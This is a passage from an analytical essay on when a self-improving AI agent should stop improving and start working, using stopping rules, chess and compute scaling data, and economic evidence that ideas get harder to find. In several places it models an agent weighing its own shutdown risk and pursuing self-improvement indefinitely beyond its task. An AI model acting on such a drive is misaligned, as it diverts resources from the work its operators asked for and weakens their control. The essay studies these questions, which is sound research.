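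If an agent could be destroyed while it improves itself, postponing work is more dangerous than the average payoff suggests. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a coin game in which a player's winnings keep growing until the first tails, when the player loses everything. If the winnings grow fast enough, another toss is always worth more on average than quitting, so a player who maximizes average winnings never quits and is certain to lose. An agent that grows by 50 per cent a year and runs a 10 per cent yearly risk of destruction is in much the same position. It would achieve far more on average by waiting 50 years than by starting now, but it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long.

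Charitable foundations face a version of this problem. They can spend their money now or invest it and have more to spend later. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, argues that American law strongly encourages them to save even when present needs are great, because the tax advantages grow more valuable the longer the money stays unspent.

### Improving and working at the same time

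Most agents don't have to finish improving before they start work. The economist Yoram Ben-Porath modeled this choice in a 1967 paper, *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*. In his model, people divide their time between earning and learning until they retire. Their human capital, meaning the skills and knowledge that make them productive, helps them do both. But learning has diminishing returns at any given time, so the tenth hour of study in a day adds less than the first. The model predicts that people will study full time when young, then combine work with less and less training, and stop training just before retirement.

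In a simple version of the model, an agent has ten years and a starting capability of 1. Each year its capability rises by the square root of the amount of capability it devotes to improvement, so quadrupling that amount only doubles the gain. The best plan is to do nothing but improve for four years, and then to reduce the share steadily:

| Years since start | 0 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
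| Share spent on improvement | 100% | 53% | 29% | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

The agent gets 72 units of work done. If it had to finish improving before it started work, it could do at most 64, by improving for six years and working for four. The difference comes entirely from diminishing returns to effort. If twice the effort always brought twice the improvement, switching suddenly from improving to working would still be the best plan.

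If the agent has endless work, no deadline and a discount rate of 5 per cent, it should improve itself full time for 18 years, until its capability reaches 100. From then on, it should devote 100 units of capability to improvement for ever, which raises its capability by 10 every year. Those 100 units become a smaller and smaller share of its resources, falling to a tenth after another 90 years. Measured as this share, the agent's drive to improve itself fades towards zero, even though its horizon never gets shorter.

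Ben-Porath also allowed for skills that wear out, which keeps the drive from fading completely. If the agent loses 5 per cent of its capability each year because its tools go out of date or its tasks change, the share it spends on improvement settles at 25 per cent. All of that goes into replacing what it loses, so its capability stops growing.

An agent also has no reason to wait for improvements that arrive while it works. Sevilla and colleagues first assumed that a developer has to buy all its chips before training begins. If the budget is growing quickly, the developer then has a strong reason to wait, and the best training run lasts only about nine months. If the developer can add chips during the run, the growing budget is no longer a reason to delay, and the best length returns to 3.6 years. Similarly, an agent that learns mainly by doing its job should start early.

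### When more thinking is worthwhile

Agents also make this choice on a much smaller scale whenever they decide whether to think for another second before acting. AI researchers have used metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, to work out when a machine should stop thinking. They borrowed the idea of the value of information, which Bostrom uses to explain why agents want to know things. The value of a piece of information is the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve with it and without it, so information that will never change the agent's decisions has no value to it.

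Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to computation in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Suppose a robot can take one route worth 10, or another equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. The second route averages 9, so without further thought the robot should take the first. If a calculation would reveal what the second route is worth, the robot can take that route when it is worth 14 and the first one otherwise, which averages 12. The calculation therefore adds 2, and the robot should do it if the time required is worth less than 2. If the second route could be worth at most 9.5, no calculation about it would change the robot's choice, so the robot should stop thinking and set off.

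Deciding whether to think also takes time, so Russell and Wefald looked for quick estimates. One simplification was to value each calculation as if the robot had to act right after it. This can make the robot stop thinking too soon, because two calculations may together change its choice when neither would alone. Self-improvement has the same problem, because a design for a faster chip may not help an agent until it can also make the chip. Eric Horvitz studied similar trade-offs in emergency medicine, where a more accurate diagnosis may come too late to help the patient.

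### How far ahead real agents would look

If an agent has only hours of work ahead, almost no lengthy improvement is worthwhile. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay sceptical about the dangers of self-improving AI, argues that designers skilled enough to build an AI that could take over the universe would hardly forget to limit its time, space and energy.

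A time limit restrains the drive if the designers manage to put it into the goal itself. A limit on the size of the task is weaker, because an agent that wants to finish quickly may still spend most of its time on improvement first. If the agent doesn't care when it finishes and wants only the best chance of success, time spent on improvement doesn't set back its goal. It could keep improving itself for as long as doing so raised that chance at all, much as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

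Designers of planning software have to choose its horizon, and they sometimes do so for mathematical convenience. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that a discount factor is a simple way to keep the total value of an endless future finite, but warns that designers should check whether discounting suits the problem. The effect also depends on how long each step takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. Those 100 steps take less than two minutes if the program acts every second, but more than three months if it acts once a day.

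An agent's horizon can also grow. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers agents that look about as far ahead as they have already lived, and suggests that people do roughly the same. Suppose such an agent could grow by 50 per cent a year by improving itself. It would work for its first two years, because its horizon would be too short for improvement to be worthwhile. It would then switch to improving itself. Its horizon would keep lengthening, so its drive to improve would rise with age and it would never go back to work.

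Real agents also risk being shut down. A constant yearly risk affects the stopping rule in the same way as a higher discount rate, so an agent that discounts at 5 per cent and faces a 20 per cent yearly risk should stop improving once its growth falls to about 25 per cent. The risk matters much less if a successor with the same goal would take over and inherit the improvements.

How long an agent should spend improving itself may depend on its operator's time horizon rather than its own. A coding agent that works for an hour on one request has only that hour to benefit from a better tool. But the company running the agent may expect millions of similar requests over the next year, so the company has good reason to make it spend a week building the tool, even if the agent has no reason of its own to do so.

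## How much more does an agent achieve by becoming more capable?

A computer that runs twice as fast can copy twice as many files in an hour. On many other tasks, results rise much more slowly than computing power, and on some they stop rising altogether. On others, an agent achieves nothing until it is capable enough, and then succeeds almost every time. The simplest stopping rules assume that doubling an agent's capability always doubles its results, which is true only of tasks like copying files.

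### Ten times the computing power

Chess programs work largely by looking ahead. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. Better foresight therefore takes exponentially more computing, as Thompson, Ge and Manso explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of about 242 points in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, so strength rose with the logarithm of computing power. For the board game Go, the gain was 246 points. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect 64 per cent of the points from their games, and one rated 400 above can expect 91 per cent, with a draw counting as half a point for each side.

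A logarithmic return can still be worth a lot. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the oil company BP's computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the success rate of its exploratory offshore drilling. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so avoiding a few dry ones pays for a lot of computers. But if computing power stayed the same, the success rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier oil ran out, so BP needed ten times as much computing power every three years to keep the rate level. These figures come from a single company, because the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable.

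Within a single chess program, the gain from each tenfold increase in search can shrink. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a neural network for two and a half days on eight graphics chips, then varied how many lines of play the program searched before each move.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain from ten times the searches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
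| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

A doubling added about 141 points at the start of this range and 41 at the end. Part of the fall may have come from the program running several searches at once at the two highest settings, which can make each search less useful. Braun also trained a network about a thirteenth of the size, which needed 100,000 searches to play about as well as the full network did with 1,000. An agent that gains little from searching further may therefore still gain a lot from judging positions better.

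A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, used chess to question Good's intelligence explosion. Chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. The author considered what would happen if designing better machines were like playing chess, with a machine's intelligence rising at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Going from a million units of intelligence to two million would then speed up progress by only 5 per cent. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly like T log(T), barely faster than a straight line. The author thought it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but accepted that nobody can be sure.

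Returns like these would rule out an explosion, but they wouldn't necessarily end an agent's drive to improve. Suppose an agent has 100 years, does 10 units of work a year, and can do one more unit a year each time its computing power doubles. If its computing power doubles with each year of improvement, then under the stopping rule for a deadline it should improve for 45 years. If each year of improvement only adds as much computing power as it started with, it should stop after nine.

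### The same progress on three scales

Whether returns diminish also depends on how we measure results. Suppose a chess program starts out as strong as an opponent that never improves, and gains 242 Elo points from each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Computing power | Elo lead | Points from 100 games | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 242 | 80 | 4 |
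| 100 | 484 | 94 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 98.5 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 968 | 99.6 | 263 |

All three columns describe the same games, but the Elo lead rises steadily, the score from 100 games levels off, and the number of points won for each one lost quadruples every time. An agent that earns a fixed prize for each win should care about the score, and would soon have little reason to buy more computing power. The last column should matter more to an agent that has to stop playing after its first defeat, because it roughly indicates how long that agent will last.

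Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained about 38 Elo points a year on average. That is a straight line on the Elo scale, but it also means that the number of points a program could win for each one it lost against a fixed opponent grew by about 24 per cent a year, which is exponential. This weakens the Princeton argument, because we can't tell from the shape of the chess graph how fast machines would improve at designing machines.

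In chess, whether a stronger program's lead grows or shrinks with more thinking time can depend on the scale used to measure it. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the developers of the chess program Stockfish, compares version 17 with version 14, which is three years older. In very short games, the newer version was 108 Elo points ahead. When both had six times as long to think, its lead fell to 72. But better play leads to more draws, and draws pull ratings together. The developers therefore used another scale, which compares how often each version came out ahead when the two played the same opening twice, once with each colour. On that scale, the lead rose from 155 to 205. They also estimated that the older version would need about 6 times as much thinking time to match the newer one in the short games, and about 16 times as much in the longer ones.

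Ratings in the Computer Chess Index (2026) show a similar effect over a longer period. Between 2018 and January 2026, Stockfish gained 470 points in the shortest games on the list but only 268 in the longest.

But draws don't explain all of the decline. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a set of computer chess tests from 2018, giving Stockfish 9 twice as much time as an identical opponent gained it 109 Elo points in the fastest games and 45 in the slowest. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, Laskos quotes Adam Hair, another contributor to the same forum, who thought such declines would be much smaller without draws. Leaving draws out of the Stockfish results, the copy with more time won about five games for every loss in the fastest games, but only a little over two in the slowest. Extra time therefore brought diminishing returns even without draws, although the slowest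 match lasted only 100 games.

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes an argument about hardware that also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. He concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, and invites anyone who disagrees to suggest a measure on which performance has grown exponentially.

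Points won for each point lost at chess would be one such measure. But Thorstad also asks why growth on any such measure should bring equal growth in the ability to design intelligent machines, or in power over the world, and success at chess doesn't show that it would. His own comparison has a similar difficulty, because "33 million times more intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale. An agent deciding whether to improve itself doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, because its utility function already gives a value to each result.

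### Tasks with a ceiling

In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the right reply to every move never loses, but can't force a win against somebody who knows the same. More intelligence wouldn't improve on that. Chess is more complicated, but the best play may be close to a similar limit. In correspondence chess, players can take weeks over a move and usually consult chess programs. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95 per cent of games between the top players end in draws, and that draws became more common as players got stronger, until they were "nearly inevitable". Before strong programs were available, Hans Berliner won a world correspondence championship with twelve more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

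Draws in over-the-board games between humans are weaker evidence of a ceiling, because they also depend on what the players want. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) suggests that professionals often prefer safety to winning. It links a lower draw rate in recent games to the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more than a draw.

The ceiling on performance depends on the task, so agents that do equally well on one task can differ on a harder one. The Stockfish developers report that top programs draw almost every game from balanced positions, but that the gaps between them widen again if one side starts with a clear advantage. Similarly, an agent that gets full marks on an exam can't improve its mark, but it might still have a lot of room to improve on a harder exam. If it only wants to pass the first exam, the harder one gives it no reason to study.

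An agent that can no longer improve its results may still want to reach them faster. The Stockfish developers reported that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. That speed helps someone with thousands of games to analyse, but not someone who has a month to analyse one.

### Tasks that lack information

Computers have made weather forecasts much more accurate. Thompson and colleagues report that the average error in the American weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The error fell by about a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in computing power. Much of the extra power goes into dividing the atmosphere into smaller blocks, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computing.

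But weather is also chaotic, which means tiny differences in today's conditions can become large ones later. Forecasters therefore run the same model many times from slightly different starting points, which can take 50 to 100 times as much computing. They can then see how uncertain a forecast is, but not which starting point was right. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in the starting measurements doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately would then extend a useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately would extend it by only 20 days. An agent with perfect software could still benefit from better instruments, even though more computing power would no longer help it.

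In the records to 2017, forecasters show little sign of having reached such a limit, since extra computing power helped seven-day forecasts almost as much as three-day ones. But some limits are absolute. If nobody recorded what a farmer ate for breakfast one morning in 1200, and no trace survives, no agent can find out, however capable it is.

### When a little more makes all the difference

In mathematics, small improvements can matter much more. In 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that had been open for decades. A system slightly too weak to find such a proof may achieve nothing, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

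Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about one chance in 23,000 of completing the proof. At 99.9 per cent its chance is 37 per cent, and at 99.99 per cent it is 90 per cent. On a test of single steps, the first improvement would add less than one point and the second less than a tenth of a point. Real systems can do better by checking their work and trying again, but they still need to find every step.

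Once the system can nearly always complete the proof, further improvement adds little. Increasing its accuracy on each step from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent raises its chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent. If it wants to prove only that theorem, its drive to improve may then fade. But if it also wants to prove a theorem that takes 100,000 steps, the same improvement raises its chance from less than one in 20,000 to 37 per cent. Thorstad accepts that AI abilities sometimes appear suddenly as systems grow, but objects that somebody still has to show why a few sudden jumps would be likely to lead to superintelligence.

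### What larger brains did for our ancestors

Yudkowsky calls the most pessimistic view of self-improvement the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, an agent that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only log(w). If it puts in 1,000 units, it gets back about seven, and reinvesting those seven raises the return by less than 0.01. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would, on the same view, accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

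Yudkowsky replies with evidence from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so humans didn't need brains a hundred times larger to build cities and fly to the Moon. Evolution also doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each new improvement. Yudkowsky argues that if natural selection could produce such gains by blind trial and error, an intelligent agent that deliberately redesigned itself should do much better.

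Yudkowsky also uses the growth of the brain as evidence. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use to our ancestors, more efficient brains should have shrunk, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will use more efficient light bulbs to save electricity. Instead brains grew, which suggests that larger brains still improved thinking and that better thinking still helped people survive and have children. Yudkowsky acknowledges that brain growth is weak evidence about the size of the returns, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work rather than in their size. He also thinks the returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

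Another objection, which Yudkowsky discusses, is that people reached the Moon through shared knowledge. Language and writing let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and a species can acquire that ability only once. If so, making individuals even cleverer might bring much smaller gains. Yudkowsky replies that people may have developed only a small part of this ability, because AI systems could copy whole skills from one mind to another. But the first 1 per cent of the ability might have mattered more than the other 99. He responds that the printing press improved an ability people already had, yet seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech.

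Even large past returns may not continue. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much less able to design computers. The evolutionary record is much better evidence because it covers millions of years, but it too stops at human intelligence.

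### Goals that leave little to gain

The same intelligence can help enormously with one goal and very little with another. Yudkowsky uses the fact that von Neumann had only one child to show that greater intelligence doesn't always mean more descendants.

Becoming more capable helps an agent least when it can already get the best possible result almost every time and doesn't mind how long it takes or what resources it uses. It also helps little when chance or missing information limits the results, even if those results are poor. An agent that wants to predict fair coin tosses will be right half the time no matter how intelligent it becomes.

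For other goals, the value of a small improvement depends on how much work the agent has left to do, as it did for the woodcutter. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a $1 million innovation improves everything a company does by 1 per cent. This is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but a great one for a company worth $1 billion.

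## Do new ideas get harder to find, and does that reduce the search for them?

After a company has paid $1 million for a 1 per cent improvement, the next 1 per cent may cost $2 million, because the company has already used the easiest ideas. A self-improving agent faces the same problem, and how long it should keep improving itself depends on how quickly the required effort grows. Nobody has long records of such an agent, but economists have compared research effort with results over several decades for computer chips, crops, medicine and the whole American economy. In almost every case, the same percentage gain required more and more research, and people responded by doing far more of it.

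### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. The economist Charles Jones proposed an influential version in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets their baseline productivity. λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort rises. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

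β says how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Its meaning is clearest after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage for ever. Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth assumed this, and Romer saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were shrinking. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of what already exists. If β is above 1, even the amount they add shrinks.

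### Counting researchers and results

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested Romer's assumption. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If β is 0, research productivity should stay constant. The figures here come from the 2017 working paper, and the version published in 2020 reached the same conclusion.

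"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average earnings of men with a university degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, whether it went on salaries or equipment. Less talented researchers count for less, as long as they earn less. This unit also suits the question of how much an agent should improve itself, because it measures research by the skilled work that could have been done instead.

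The calculation assumes that λ is 1. If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, some of the measured decline comes from that duplication rather than from ideas getting harder to find. But the duplication would have to be huge to explain the results. Even if λ were only 0.5, an 18-fold increase in researchers should still have made progress about four times as fast.

### What they found

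The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuous growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but growth didn't speed up, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of the decline range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which companies' spending they counted. In the table, the crop figures count only research on better seeds, and the disease figures measure research by published clinical trials.

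| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | −5.1% | |
| Heart disease deaths | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | |
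| Sales of listed companies | Three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |

Yields of the four crops studied roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year, while the effective number of researchers working on better corn and soybean seeds rose 23-fold. The declines in research productivity are smaller if research on pesticides and herbicides is also counted. On that measure, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 per cent a year, the only exception to the decline among the fields studied.

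For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs and the years of life saved by falling death rates instead of using percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure had dropped to just over one. But it had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

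For listed companies, the economists took growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of companies and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the figures for chips, because a company's sales can grow or stagnate for reasons unrelated to its research.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures productivity in the economy as a whole by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by almost half, so research productivity, which is productivity growth divided by research effort, fell 41-fold.

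The case that new ideas are getting harder to find needs both national figures and figures for individual fields. The national figures are evidence against the possibility that new fields make up for exhausted ones, as electricity followed steam, which could keep research productivity steady across the economy even as it fell in every field. The economy might also need more researchers only because it has more products to improve, but the figures for chips and crops show research becoming less productive even within a single product. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining possibility, that all the extra researchers are improving existing products while a constant number invent new ones at a constant rate, but they think this unlikely in a growing economy.

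### Why β is lowest for chips

Chips have the lowest β, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's, because β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips, that is 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5 per cent divided by 1.5 per cent, which is more than 3.

Each doubling of chip density raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15 per cent, whereas doubling the whole economy's productivity would make the next doubling about ten times as hard. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly, mainly because chip makers expanded their research so fast and doubled density about 21 times, so the small increases compounded.

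The values of β depend on how researchers are paid and counted. In their *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom and colleagues let the wage used to count researchers rise by an extra 1 per cent a year, in case the average graduate had become less talented. This reduced β for the economy to 2.5 but left it at 0.2 for chips. If λ is below 1, β is lower by the same proportion. When growth is steady, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, which equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. It also matters when AI systems feed their own labour back into research.

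β also depends on the scale used to measure the technology. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows half as fast as the count, and β doubles to 0.4. Comparing chips with corn is therefore a little like comparing Elo ratings with points won at chess. The low β for chips doesn't prove that chip designers face easier problems than plant breeders, since a hundred times as many transistors may be worth much less to a user than a hundred times as much corn.

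### Is exponential growth a fair test?

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. On an absolute scale, the result for chips reverses, with each effective researcher in 2014 adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in 1971. This reversal happens whenever β is below 1. The choice of scale matters much less for corn. Even if yields doubled over the period, counting bushels instead of percentages would only reduce the decline from 52-fold to 26-fold.

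Percentage gains in capability are usually the right measure for an agent deciding when to stop improving itself, because the stopping rules depend on its growth rate. An extra 100 units of capability are worth a lot to an agent that has 100, but very little to one that has a million.

The blog Nintil rechecked the chip data because Intel seemed to dominate the results. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold, so Intel might simply have become worse at research. Nintil then left out the chip designers and counted only the manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip-making equipment. Their wage-adjusted research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, so the decline in research productivity remained. Nintil also cites a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, who applied the same method to companies in Germany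 and China and found the same pattern.

But Nintil doubts the pattern shows anything going wrong. Modern physicists attempt harder projects than Marie Curie did, but they have computers and better materials. A positive β means the difficulty has grown faster than the tools have improved, and Nintil has no good explanation for why that would happen. One possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones, another economist, found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. An AI system that can absorb a whole field's literature quickly might avoid some of this delay, so β could be lower for AI researchers than for human ones.

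### Harder to find or harder to use?

If the number of researchers grows quickly, their average ability may fall. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu shows that average research productivity declines as more workers move from production into innovation, but only temporarily. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for differences in talent by weighting researchers by pay, which works only if pay reflects research ability. Nintil suspects that it often doesn't in universities, but thinks the chip industry has more reason to pay for results. An AI system that expands its research by running more copies of itself wouldn't see average ability fall, because all the copies are equally able.

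Fort and colleagues object more broadly to inferring the supply of new ideas from growth in output, as Bloom and colleagues do, because regulation, weak competition or slow adoption can hold back growth even when ideas are plentiful. They therefore matched patents to nearly all American companies with employees, and looked separately at how much research it took to get a patent and how much growth went with the patents.

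They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. Patents per dollar fell among listed companies, the group Bloom and colleagues had studied. But listed companies accounted for a shrinking share of patents, and they still produced more of the most novel and most cited patents per dollar. Within a given company, a 10 per cent increase in research spending went with 2.5 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.6 per cent more at the end.

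The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. Factors other than patents increasingly held growth back after the early 2000s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that, if so, adding human or AI researchers may raise growth less than the standard account implies.

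These results conflict less with Bloom and colleagues' findings than the papers' titles suggest, because patents per dollar and research productivity are different measures. Suppose β is 0.5 and the stock of ideas grows fourfold. Each researcher then finds twice as many new ideas a year, but those ideas increase the stock by only half the percentage they did before. So patents per dollar can rise even with a β between 0 and 1. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents from each extra dollar don't necessarily mean faster growth in the stock of patents. They also found that the total stock has been growing faster. But research spending nearly tripled after adjusting for inflation, so the stock's growth rate would have had to nearly triple to keep research productivity constant. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, since companies keep some inventions secret and patent others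 of little value.

The objection is strongest for the national and company figures, where many things besides research affect growth. It hardly affects the result for chips, because regulation and weak competition don't change the number of transistors on an existing chip. Clancy, who reviewed the debate for the OECD, found considerable agreement that the data show constant research effort has not usually produced constant percentage growth. It is much less certain how much of the slowdown in the wider economy comes from ideas getting harder to find, so 3.4 is a shaky estimate of β.

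### Why people kept searching

The 18-fold fall in research productivity does not show that research had become a poor investment, because chip makers increased their research effort 18-fold in the same period. Much of the fall happened because this extra research used up the easier ideas. If the companies had stopped their research in 1975, research productivity in chips would have stayed high but gone unused.

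Bloom and colleagues think so much money went into chips because nearly every industry uses computers, so demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising cost of improving them. To use invented numbers, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in a product once took 10 years of skilled work, and customers spent the equivalent of 2,000 years of such work on the product annually. The improvement was worth about 20 years of work annually. Later, the same improvement takes 180 years of work, but the market is a hundred times larger, so the improvement is worth about 2,000 years of work annually. Looking for ideas is therefore a better investment than before, even though they have become 18 times harder to find.

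A larger population has the same effect, because more people can use an idea once someone has discovered it. Rising incomes make a 1 per cent improvement worth more money, but they also raise the wages of the people who look for it. These effects can cancel out, so higher incomes encourage research mainly where people spend a growing share of their money, as they have on health care.

Population growth explains only part of the increase. The American population less than tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while effective research effort rose 23-fold, so the share of the country's resources that went into research rose more than sevenfold. Some of this increase is spending on software, films and books, which the national measure includes. Even so, the share rose while ideas got harder to find, so the drive to search for them did not level off.

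The share of workers doing research can't keep rising for ever. At the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. Once the share stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the workforce, and technology grows at λ/β times that rate. If that ratio is 0.3 and the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, productivity grows by only 0.3 per cent a year. According to Nintil, research is still very far from taking up a large part of the economy. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* notes that growth has sped up over the long run of history, which suggests that people's ability to find ideas generally improved faster than ideas became harder to find.

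### What carries over to a single agent

A single agent may not have a growing market. But if its operators keep giving it more work, or if each gain in capability makes new projects worthwhile, its position is much like the chip industry's, and harder ideas need not reduce its search. An agent that only has to translate one cookbook is in a different position, because its task doesn't grow. Some of the research in the national figures may also be what Bloom and colleagues call "defensive", meant to protect a company's market position, and an agent without rivals doesn't need that kind of research.

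Even without growing demand, harder ideas reduce the time an agent should spend on improvement much less than one might expect. Suppose an agent already devotes all its resources to improvement, can't get more, and doesn't become a better researcher as it improves. Under Jones's equation, its capability follows the power law from the earlier deadline calculations, with the exponent p equal to 1/β. The table shows how long such an agent should improve before it starts work, if its capability initially grows at 50 per cent a year.

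| β | 10 years until deadline | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | 6.7 years | 82 years | 832 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 49 years | 499 years |
| 3.4 (US economy) | 1.8 years | 22 years | 227 years |
| 7.2 (corn) | 1 year | 12 years | 122 years |

As the horizon gets longer, the share of time spent on improvement approaches 1/(1 + β), which is smaller for a higher β but always above zero. Even with a β as high as that for corn, an agent with a thousand years should spend more than a century on improvement.

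Each of these agents does stop searching, because each has a deadline. An agent with endless work also stops if it discounts later results. Unlike the chip makers, it has the same resources for research every year, so its growth slows until another year of improvement is no longer worth the wait. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, it should stop after about 90 years if β is 0.2, and after about five if β is 3.4.

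## When does self-improvement outrun the rising difficulty of ideas?

When human engineers design a better chip, their team stays the same size. An AI system that makes itself twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and all of them can work on the next improvement. That improvement will probably be harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the extra copies more than make up for the extra difficulty.

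### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky used the Chicago reactor to introduce k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He used k as a metaphor for the returns on putting mental work into building better minds, and sketched three possible futures.

If k is well below 1, the result is the intelligence fizzle, in which returns are logarithmic. Intel, for example, would stop building new chip factories because faster chips achieved so little. The drive toward self-improvement would fade along with growth, because further improvements wouldn't be worth having.

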